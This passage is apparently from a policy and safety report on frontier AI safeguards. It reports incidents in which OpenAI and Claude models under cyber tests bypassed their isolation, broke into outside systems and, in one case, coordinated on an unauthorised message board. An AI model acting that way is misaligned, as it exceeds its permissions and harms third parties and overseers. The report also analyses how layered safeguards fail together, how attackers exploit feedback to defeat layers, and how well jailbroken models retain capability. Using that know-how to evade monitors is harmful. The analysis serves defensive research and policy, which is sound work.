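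Anthropic has since alleged much larger campaigns. It told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September it was accusing seven Chinese laboratories (ClawBeat, 2026, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*). One alleged Alibaba campaign involved 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the February total for three companies. Better detection could explain part of the increase.

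The methods ClawBeat lists also include using stolen credit cards and API keys, and buying transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. A company that buys transcripts doesn't need an account with Anthropic, so Anthropic has no account to close.

These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused laboratories. Anthropic also supports US restrictions on chip exports to China, and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. It says it attributed each of the February campaigns with high confidence, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms. But the number of exchanges does not show how much the rival models improved, which matters more for safety.

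Anthropic also warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain its safeguards. It reports no test of such a model, but part of the claim follows from how distillation works. Classifiers, account checks and logs run outside the model, so nobody can copy them by collecting its answers. A model trained on Claude's refusals might learn to refuse similar requests, but the February campaigns mostly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, so the collected answers probably contained few refusals of dangerous requests.

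The copy's safeguards therefore depend mainly on what its maker adds. In FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attackers with little skill nearly always succeeded, so at least one of the accused companies has released a model with weak safeguards. The test cannot show whether distillation contributed to that weakness or to the model's abilities.

A copy is also unlikely to have all of the original's capabilities. Its makers can train it only on the answers they collected, which included few exploits and little dangerous biology if Claude's safeguards worked. General skill could still carry over, because training a model to write and debug complex software also teaches it much of what it needs to find flaws in software. Millions of coding exchanges seem less likely to teach it virology. Distillation from a well-guarded model is therefore probably a bigger concern for hacking than for biological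 weapons, though this is an inference from how the training works, not a measured result.

A developer that detects a campaign can stop the collection and give weaker answers to the requests it recognises, but it cannot take back the answers already collected. Anthropic watched MiniMax's campaign from data collection through to the launch of the finished model.

### Access inside the company

A developer's own staff use a new model first, often with fewer safeguards than any later customer gets. One reason is that developers switch safeguards off for some tests, as AISI does. OpenAI, for example, ran a hacking test without its production classifiers to estimate its models' maximum cyber abilities (OpenAI, 2026).

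During that evaluation, in July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed these actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents (separately running copies of the models) communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

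Rules about which customers may use a model offer no protection when the model's own actions during a test cause the harm. This can happen without anyone deceiving a vetting team or stealing an engineer's password. Protection then depends on which systems the model can reach.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. As Anthropic says is standard for such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. One outside partner had built all four evaluations, so the weak point, as with Mythos Preview, was an environment that another company had set up.

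Logs make it possible to investigate incidents afterwards, but investigators still have to know what to look for. Anthropic had records of all four incidents but took a long time to find some of them. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. That search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in that set. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

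Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three incidents, and a separate one during AISI's testing, partly to a failure of operational security. It also attributes them to the models' behaviour, including a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

Leaving every safeguard on during tests would avoid some of this danger, but it could hide an ability that the developer needs to know about before release. OpenAI is instead strengthening the protections around its tests. It is building more isolated environments, restricting internet access, tightening control over the weights, and using more computing power to monitor the models' reasoning so that it can intervene sooner.

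## Whether layers fail independently

Every safeguard and access control fails sometimes, so developers use several at once, hoping that if an attacker gets past one, another will stop them. Engineers call this defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists it as a core principle of its approach to safety and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse.

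The mathematical case for the strategy assumes that whether one layer misses an attack has no bearing on whether another does. The chance that an attack gets past every layer is then the product of the layers' miss rates. Dung and Mai imagine ten protections that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion, which is far better than a single protection that fails one time in a hundred. If the ten always fail in the same circumstances, the chance of total failure is still one in ten, and nine of the protections add nothing.

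Few people would dispute that each layer misses something. The argument depends on whether those misses are unrelated, because if they are, multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the correct combined rate.

The best-known picture of defence in depth comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared an organisation's protections to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and harm occurs when the holes in all the slices line up. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes open and close at random, and the model emphasises randomness rather than deliberate action. This suits a hospital, where the wrong drug gets past the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse by accident, but someone attacking an AI model deliberately looks for a place where the holes already line up.

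### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose a model has three layers of safeguards and each misses 5% of attacks. If the misses are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of attacks get through, or 1 in 8,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses have the same cause, such as a type of harm that none of the designers thought of. These shared misses let 0.5% of attacks (a tenth of 5%) past all three layers. The remaining misses are still independent and add only about 0.01%. About 1 in 200 attacks therefore gets through, roughly 40 times as many as the product rule gives. When several layers fail at once for one shared reason, it is called a common-cause failure.

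The difference matters more when an attacker can keep trying:

| Layers, each missing 5% of attacks | One attempt succeeds | At least one success in 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts | In 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, unrelated misses | 1 in 8,000 | 1% | 12% | 71% |
| Four, unrelated misses | 1 in 160,000 | 0.06% | 0.6% | 6% |
| Three, a tenth of misses shared | about 1 in 200 | 40% | 99% | almost certain |
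| Four, a tenth of misses shared | about 1 in 200 | 39% | 99% | almost certain |

The miss rates are invented, but they illustrate which improvements help when layers share a weakness. A fourth layer with the same weakness, or better training that removes only the unrelated misses, would stop few additional attacks. Halving the shared misses would roughly halve successful attacks.

Even fully independent layers give limited protection against automated attacks, because software can easily make ten thousand attempts. The table also treats each attempt as unrelated to earlier ones. Someone who has found the shared weakness can reuse it and succeed much more often than the table suggests.

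### Why layers miss the same attacks

Two layers can miss the same attacks even if they share no parts, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose nine in ten attacks are crude and both layers always catch them, while the rest are well disguised and each layer catches only half. Each layer then misses 5% of all attacks, so by the product rule both should miss 0.25%. But a quarter of the disguised attacks get past both layers, which is 2.5% of all attacks, or ten times the prediction.

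Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for this that builds on a 1985 model by the software researchers Eckhardt and Lee. Ghanem applies it to one AI system that writes code and another that checks it, but it works equally well for two safeguards. If a and b are the chances that each layer misses a particular attack, then across all attacks:

P(both miss) = average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

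The product rule includes only the first term. The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for one layer to stop also tend to be hard for the other. In the example above, the covariance contributes 2.25 of the 2.5 percentage points.

Shared parts can make the covariance larger. Ghanem lists six things two AI systems may share: their training data, the model they descend from, their training procedure and vendor, the tools around them, their method of checking, and the standard they check against. A classifier fine-tuned from the model it protects may misread the same requests as that model. Two classifiers trained on the same examples will have the same gaps in their training data. An input classifier and a model trained to refuse harmful requests also read the same text, so wording that misleads one may mislead the other.

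Errors in the standard are a particular problem because every layer can work as intended and still let the harm through. Anthropic retrained Fable's biology classifier on data produced from written rules. If such rules wrongly class a dangerous activity as harmless, every layer trained on them will probably allow it, however many there are.

Layers can also fail together if one team configures them all, since a single mistake may switch off several. Some access failures defeat several layers at once too. Someone who steals the password to a security engineer's Mythos account gets past both the account check and the cyber classifiers, and someone who copies the weights escapes every layer outside the model.

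The product rule also assumes that any one layer can block an attack by itself. That isn't true of OpenAI's two-stage check, where the slower model checks only what the fast classifier has flagged. If each stage independently missed 5% of attacks, together they would miss nearly 10%, because an attack would need to get past only one of them.

An attacker may be able to beat the layers one at a time. With three independent layers that each miss 5% of attacks, someone who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs 8,000 attempts on average. If the service reveals which layer stopped each attempt, and the attacker can keep whatever worked against the earlier layers, they need about 20 attempts per layer, or 60 in all. Real attacks are more complicated, because a change that gets past one layer may trigger another. But the example shows that statistical independence is not enough if the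 service reveals too much about which layer stopped an attempt.

Developers have reasons to give some of this feedback. The notice that Fable shows when it switches to a weaker model helps legitimate users, but an attacker can also learn from it that a classifier, rather than the model's own refusal training, stopped the request.

### Measurements on AI safeguards

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026), Yang measured how often different safeguards for AI agents miss the same things. Agents are models that act on a computer, for example by running commands or changing files. Developers often use gates to check each action before it goes ahead. Yang ran five gates on 1,119 example actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One gate was a set of 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for known patterns. The other four were language models used as judges, three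 from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. The product rule predicts that 1.1% of these actions would get past both judges, but 5.2% did. When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time. The correlation between their misses was about 0.43, where 0 means the misses are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

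The fixed rules were less accurate than either of those judges and missed 13.4%. But the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, almost exactly what the product rule predicts.

Yang also converts each result into the number of independent layers that would have performed equally well. Two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, depending on the pair and on whether asking for human review counts as stopping an action. All four judges together were equivalent to less than two layers, and the rules plus one judge to between 1.8 and 2.1. Using judges from different companies did not help much. When Yang added a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, its misses overlapped with the other judges' about as much as theirs did with each other.

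A gate's accuracy when tested alone was therefore a poor guide to how much it added to a stack. An extra pack of rules for cloud computing reduced the rule gate's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting requests for human review as misses. But it caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed, because judges already caught nearly all the extra actions it covered. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the actions by itself, yet it caught a few that the judges had missed.

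The results for the rules come from tests in which nobody was trying to evade the gates, and Yang points out that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rules also missed 52.9% of the actions in a set about cloud systems and software infrastructure, which they were not designed to cover. On another team's examples, where every gate missed most of the cases, the overlap between rules and judges was about halfway between the level expected under independence and the maximum possible. Yang's planned formal test did not establish that the rules and judges were independent, mostly because the data left too much uncertainty. The study therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that Yang detected no correlation between them in the main data.

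The closest earlier work is Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues' *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (2026), which tested seven safeguards around small open-weight models. The safeguards included filters for unnatural text, a guard model that classifies requests, and probes that read the protected model's internal signals. Software tried to get 100 harmful requests past each safeguard separately, adapting its prompts as it went. The first version of the study reported positive correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 in all fifteen pairs of safeguards that the team could measure.

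The team suspected that the safeguards failed together because they all surrounded the same model. They have since revised the study and retitled it *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, and the new results no longer support that explanation. This time they also ran the attack repeatedly with no safeguards in place. Any two of these runs tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that. So a high correlation between two safeguards may show only that some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others.

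Differences in difficulty explained 71% of the correlation on the main model but only 34% on a second one. Alotaibi and colleagues could not identify the cause of the rest. The shared model might be responsible, but all the safeguards also faced the same test requests, and the same software graded the answers. To separate these explanations, the team would have had to change the underlying model while keeping the safeguards the same. Yang had similar trouble. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess shared misses, depending on how Yang measured it.

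Not knowing the cause makes the problem harder to fix, but the product rule is still wrong. When Alotaibi and colleagues ran the six weaker safeguards together, 57% of attacks succeeded. Multiplying the six separate success rates gives about 14%. A more careful estimate, which counts only requests that had beaten all six safeguards separately, is still only 47%. The stack was weak to begin with, since five of the six safeguards hardly reduced the attack's success when tested alone, and even the best let through 65%.

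The seventh safeguard, the guard model, provided nearly all of the protection. On its own it let through 3% of attacks, while the complete stack let through 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But a different attack program got past the guard 19% of the time while testing only about a thirtieth as many prompts. Multiplying miss rates measured with different attacks is therefore risky even if the layers are independent, because each rate may greatly understate how often that layer would miss the attack the developer ends up facing.

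These were small, older models, and each attack was a single exchange rather than a long conversation, so the percentages are weak evidence about Fable or GPT-6 Astra. But evaluators probably still need to attack the assembled system instead of estimating its strength from its parts.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers were arguing about whether failures are independent long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs. If the programs fail independently, a wrong majority should be very rare.

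The classic test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program, without communicating, to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million test inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from a few difficult geometric calculations.

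Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using the original specification, five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed an initial screen. If these programs failed independently, two or more should have failed together on about 115 of the million inputs, but this happened on 429.

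The cause was clearer here than in the studies of safeguards. Many of the programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle, and used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Different agents made this mistake in all three languages, so changing the agent or the language did not reliably remove it.

Voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of the single programs. But the averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and the other two programs in a group could usually outvote it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, the same number on which programs failed together within each language,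 so voting seems to have removed the individual mistakes but not the shared one.

A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), reached a similar result. Ghanem reports that it covered 224 programming problems and twelve models, and that a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently.

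One layer in a stack of safeguards is usually enough to block a request, unlike one vote among many. This makes it harder for an attack to get through, but any layer can also wrongly block a harmless request.

### What correlated layers are still worth

A defender of current practice could accept all of this and reply that layers don't need to be independent to be useful. They need only slow an attack, increase the effort it takes and make it easier to notice. In the earlier calculation, three layers with a shared weakness let through about 1 attack in 200. That is far more than the 1 in 8,000 that independent layers would let through, but about a tenth of the 1 in 20 that gets past a single layer.

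Extra attempts also give the developer more chances to notice the attacker. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 2% chance that the developer closes the account. Against one layer that misses 5% of attacks, an attacker has about a 72% chance of succeeding before losing the account. Against the three layers with a shared weakness, the chance is about 20%, and against three independent layers it is 0.6%. These rates are also invented, but they show that even layers with a shared weakness can make monitoring much more effective.

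This reply is persuasive if the attacker has one account and little time. It is weaker if the attacker can open more accounts, as the proxy networks that resell access to Claude do. With five accounts, the 20% chance becomes about two in three. A reusable jailbreak also helps the attacker, who has to find it only once and can then use it with little effort until the developer discovers and fixes it. That may take a while, because the safeguards noticed the failed attempts, while the successful one may look like ordinary use.

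The reply also justifies fewer layers than a developer might expect. Alotaibi and colleagues tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair stopped more attacks than its stronger safeguard did alone. A layer that catches only what another layer already catches adds cost and false alarms without slowing attackers down.

### Making layers more different

The most promising approach is to combine layers that work in different ways and use different information. Yang's results favour pairing fixed rules with a language model over pairing two language models. Ghanem similarly recommends deterministic tools, such as programs that check code for specific flaws, because they don't share a language model's assumptions about what looks normal. But fixed rules and deterministic tools have limited coverage, and the rules had a 52.9% miss rate on unfamiliar material. Each layer therefore has to be reasonably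 good at catching the attacks in question, as well as different from the others.

Account checks can add information that no classifier gets from the text of a request, and a new jailbreak does not make a fraudulent account look genuine. Reviewing logs over several weeks can reveal a pattern that no single request shows. A developer might also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model during training, so that a jailbreak that gets past every other layer exposes less.

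Choosing models from different companies is easier but less reliable, because companies train on much of the same public text and some models are trained on other models' answers. Ghanem cites research by Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more alike as their capabilities increase. If that trend continues, the best available judges may also be the most likely to miss the same attacks.

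Human reviewers have different weaknesses from classifiers, but they can lose this advantage if they see the classifier's verdict first. Ghanem recommends that people form their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. At OpenAI, people examine activity that automated systems have already flagged, so they can correct false alarms but are unlikely to see an attack that those systems missed.

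In theory, deliberately different layers can do better than independent ones. If one layer is strongest against the attacks that another is weakest against, the covariance in Ghanem's formula is negative, and fewer attacks get past both layers than the product rule predicts. Designing such layers requires knowing which attacks each one misses, not just its overall miss rate.

Diverse layers also tend to block more harmless requests, because layers that work differently block different ones. Based on their separate results, the seven safeguards that Alotaibi and colleagues tested would together have refused 60% of harmless prompts. When combined, they refused 83%, including 23 of the 100 test prompts that no single safeguard had refused. The model with no safeguards refused 8%.

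A developer would also have difficulty proving that its layers are independent. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare. The paper concerns failure rates lower than 1 in 8,000, but even to be 95% confident of that rate, a developer would need to see about 24,000 attacks on the complete system all fail. Automated testing can produce that many attacks, but they would also have to resemble what real attackers will try next, and no number of tests can guarantee that.

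## How much of a capability a failure releases

Suppose one thief gets Fable to explain an attack that any textbook covers, and another copies Fable's weights. Anthropic's protections have failed in both cases, but the second thief has gained far more. Five questions help to measure the difference:

| Question | Small release | Large release |
|---|---|---|
| How many dangerous tasks does the failure unblock? | Finding one flaw in one program | Every dangerous task the model can do |
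| How far does the help exceed what is freely available? | A flaw that free scanners also find | A flaw that only a few experts could find |
| How good is the output? | Plausible code that rarely works | The same quality a vetted user gets |
| How many people can use the opening? | One team of specialists | Anyone who can copy a prompt or a file |
| How long does it last? | Until the developer retrains a classifier | For good |

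A release is total if it matches the right-hand column in every row, and partial otherwise. Publishing a frontier model's weights would come closest to a total release. Almost every jailbreak of a hosted model is partial, because the developer can usually retrain a classifier or, as a last resort, withdraw the model.

A failure that releases only part of a capability can still do great damage. A thief with the password to a security engineer's Mythos account can get full-quality help with any hacking task the account allows until Anthropic cuts him off. A month of access might be enough for him to break into dozens of hospitals. By contrast, a jailbreak posted online could reach thousands of people but help them find only flaws that free tools would also find.

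Test results often give only a single success rate, which hides how much of a capability each failure released. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) covers 3,312 test cases on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When each attack was counted as either a success or a failure, 22.6% succeeded. Grading the answers on four levels to capture partial leaks of information showed that this figure understated the models' weakness. A simple count can also overstate the danger if it includes answers that look helpful but are wrong.

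### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow and universal ones. A minor jailbreak gets only safety-margin requests, or at worst ambiguous ones, past the classifiers. Anthropic calls a narrow jailbreak harmful if it unblocks a behaviour the company actually wants to stop.

With a minor jailbreak, the thief might get Fable to point out a flaw in the web server's code that other models would also have found. A narrow harmful jailbreak might get him a working exploit for that type of flaw, while Fable still refused to help him move through the company's network or write ransomware. With a universal jailbreak, he could get help at every stage of the attack.

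Anthropic considers narrow harmful jailbreaks typically low to moderate in severity, because an attacker can do only a limited amount with them. This is reasonable when an attack has several stages and the attacker needs help with most of them. But a skilled criminal may need help with only one stage, and a narrow jailbreak could be enough for that.

Testers choose where to draw the line between narrow and universal jailbreaks. Under FAR.AI's 75% threshold, a jailbreak that worked on 70% of the goals would not have counted as universal, although an attacker would hardly notice the difference. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many requests, possibly in unrelated domains.

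These definitions matter when a developer reports that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, as Anthropic did for Fable at the end of June 2026. A few days earlier, CNAS had reported, citing Anthropic's documentation, that AISI had jailbroken Fable. The testers needed hours to develop the jailbreak for single exchanges and days to extend it to long agentic tasks. Both accounts can be true if AISI's jailbreak covered too few tasks to count as universal. The share of tasks it unblocked would be more informative than whether it counted as universal.

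Estimating how much of a capability a failure releases takes a large and varied set of requests. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and four families of automated attack. Three other models voted on whether each apparent success was real. Fable and Opus 4.8 both resisted most attacks, and disguising requests in a fixed way almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies, a type that FAR.AI's test left out.

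### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

At the start of July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with hacking. It is developing the scale with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and hopes that companies and governments will use it to discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
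|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single flaw | Many different targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | A working attack on the first or second try |
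| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeping it secret | Already public |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak that gave experienced hackers something new but took weeks of careful prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease.

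A jailbroken model adds less to an attacker's capability when its output is unreliable. If it reports ten flaws and only one is real, the attacker needs expertise the model was supposed to supply in order to identify the real one.

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one. The exception is a jailbreak with no capability gain, which is rated CJS-0 however broad, easy or public it is.

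The total sets a minimum level, which assessors may use their judgement to raise but not to lower. They might raise it if the model has found a critical new flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak itself is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it if a weakness will take a long time to fix, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with others that are not yet fixed.

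*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the CJS scale. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4. It rates a harmless demonstration of a database attack, of a kind found in common tutorials, as CJS-0.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's severity level depends on the date. Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a free logging component used in a huge amount of software, became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw that month, when no other tool could. The attacker would gain a great deal, so the jailbreak would be severe. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the capability gain would be zero because every scanner already detects it, and the jailbreak would be rated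 CJS-0 even though the model's output was the same.

These scores reflect four of the five questions at the start of this section. Capability gain covers both how far the help exceeds other tools and how good it is, while ease and discoverability help show how many people could use the opening. Duration has no axis of its own and can affect the result only through the assessor's judgement, when a fix would take a long time.

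CNAS proposes a different set of axes for the US government: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks are the dangerous abilities a jailbreak releases, and diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. The main addition is depth, which distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single exchange from one that keeps working through a conversation or a long task in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth, although an attacker who can hand the model a whole task needs much less skill than one who can get only a single answer.

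### Whether a jailbreak makes the answers worse

Getting past a safeguard often requires an unusual prompt, which may make the model worse at the task. If performance dropped a lot, even a universal jailbreak would release only part of the capability.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. Testing it directly on weapons questions is difficult, because graders would need the expertise to tell a good answer from a bad one. The team instead made several models refuse harmless biology and maths questions with known answers, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of its original accuracy that a model loses:

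jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ original accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. The original accuracy comes from the model before it was trained to refuse. The jailbroken accuracy counts only questions that the model answered, so refusals do not affect it. A model that gets 80% right originally and 40% right when jailbroken has a jailbreak tax of 50%.

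The largest loss was 92%, on maths questions. In one example, the model gave a detailed solution to a problem about drug smuggling but got 7 kilograms instead of 20, an answer that someone who could not do the calculation would have had no reason to doubt.

Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and how often a jailbreak got an answer did not predict how good the answers were. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26%. Nikolić and colleagues also compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion weights. The larger versions did not lose less accuracy, which gave some reason to hope that jailbreaks would keep reducing accuracy as models improved.

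A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. The team, all from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Experienced testers had developed most of the jailbreaks against real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

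Across five multiple-choice benchmarks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the study, lost 7.7% when it could reason for as long as it needed. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, with the jailbroken scores averaged over all 28 jailbreaks:

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
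|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| Knowledge relevant to biological weapons | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Practical virology | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Planning DNA cloning | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

On every benchmark, the jailbroken Opus did better than Haiku without a jailbreak. An attacker choosing between the two would therefore do better with Opus, even though the jailbreak lowers its performance. Safety depends on how good the remaining help is, and a strong model can lose a quarter of its score and still be more useful than anything else the attacker could get.

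The losses behind the 7.7% average were also uneven. Opus lost about a quarter of its score on planning DNA cloning but no more than about 6% on any other benchmark. Stronger models generally lost more on tasks that needed more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive, because five benchmarks are too few to establish it and they differ in more than how much reasoning they need.

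The two studies tested different models and mostly different attacks, so they do not directly contradict each other. Nikolić and colleagues found the largest losses with attacks that substantially changed the request, which could confuse a model of any size. Many of the later study's jailbreaks made the request harder to read, and stronger models could read it better. Trying ten ways of asking also recovered some ability that a single attempt would have missed. The later results are more relevant to Fable because they come from newer models by the same developer.

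An average over 28 jailbreaks is still a poor guide to what a successful attacker would get, because most of the 28 no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. Of those that still do, only Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack developed at AISI, evaded the classifiers often and did little damage to the answers. In a test with 25 harmful biology requests on three Claude models, it evaded the classifiers 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%. On Opus 4.6 with unlimited reasoning, the loss was 2%. Versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifier did not produce worse answers. The next best attack got through 84% of the time on two of the three models, but reduced the model's ability by 10% to 14%. Some more elaborate disguises got through 52% to 92% of the time and reduced it by about a third.

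An attacker who can mount the strongest attack therefore loses very little of the model's capability, at least on single questions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on attacks degrading a model's output when they argue that the model is safe. Their employer would benefit from the opposite conclusion, which makes this one more credible. However, they assumed that losses on harmless biology questions carry over to harmful ones, and tested only Claude models, none as recent as Fable.

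A jailbreak of a frontier model may still be limited because it works on few tasks, few people know about it, or the developer soon fixes it. These limits depend on the developer's work or the attacker's bad luck. Poor output would limit every jailbreak without any work by the developer, but this limit has mostly disappeared for single questions.

### Small losses over a long task

The benchmarks consist of separate questions, but a real attack may need many steps that all have to work, so a small loss at each step could compound into a large one. Suppose a model completes each step of a 20-step task 95% of the time, and a jailbreak reduces this to 88%, a relative loss of about 7%. If the steps are independent and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing falls from about 36% to about 8%.

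This calculation assumes that a 7% loss on exam questions means a 7% loss at each step of a long task, which may not be true. No benchmark in either study measures the success rate of individual steps.

Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test on longer tasks. A version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals worked as a research agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks, using tools and passing some of the work to other copies of itself. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Across nine jailbreaks, it lost an average of 40% of that score, compared with 8% to 15% on the single questions. The losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, so at least one jailbreak barely reduced performance even on these longer tasks.

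Boundary Point Jailbreaking also did much worse on these long tasks than on single questions. The researchers think it interfered with the agent's instructions and that an attacker could probably adapt it. The team tried only one way of adapting existing single-question attacks to long tasks, so a specialist might lose much less than 40%. On the other hand, the jailbreaks meant to disguise the agent's work left much of it in plain text, which a monitor could have caught. The test therefore supports the idea that jailbreaks reduce performance more on long tasks, but provides little evidence of how much more.

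An attacker can also recover from some failures. In the 20-step example, suppose the attacker can tell when a step has failed and can retry it once. Each step then succeeds 98.6% of the time even with the jailbreak, and the chance of finishing rises from 8% to about 75%. This assumes the second try is independent of the first, so the estimate is too high if the model keeps making the same mistake.

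In hacking, an agent can often test whether an exploit works in seconds. In biology, a bad instruction may go unnoticed until an experiment fails weeks later, and a novice may not know which step was wrong. Losses over a long task therefore probably give more protection against biological misuse than against hacking. AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 also worked on hacking tasks with many steps, which is another reason not to expect much protection against hacking.

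### Weaknesses of the severity scale

A common scale would improve on developers' private criteria, but at present the developer can still choose the scores. In the documentation for its September models, Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. If "critical" means the same there as on the scale, this does not rule out a jailbreak at CJS-3, which is also serious.

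The rule against lowering a level only partly protects against lenient grading, because the developer also sets the original scores. A small change in the estimated capability gain can move a jailbreak down a level before the rule applies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings and decide alone how quickly to fix them. They suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics.

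CNAS proposes instead that two US government bodies run the assessment, the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. This would provide an outside check on the jailbreak's breadth and capability gain, the points on which a developer has the most reason to be optimistic. It could also have helped in the June 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the government over how serious the reported Fable jailbreak was.

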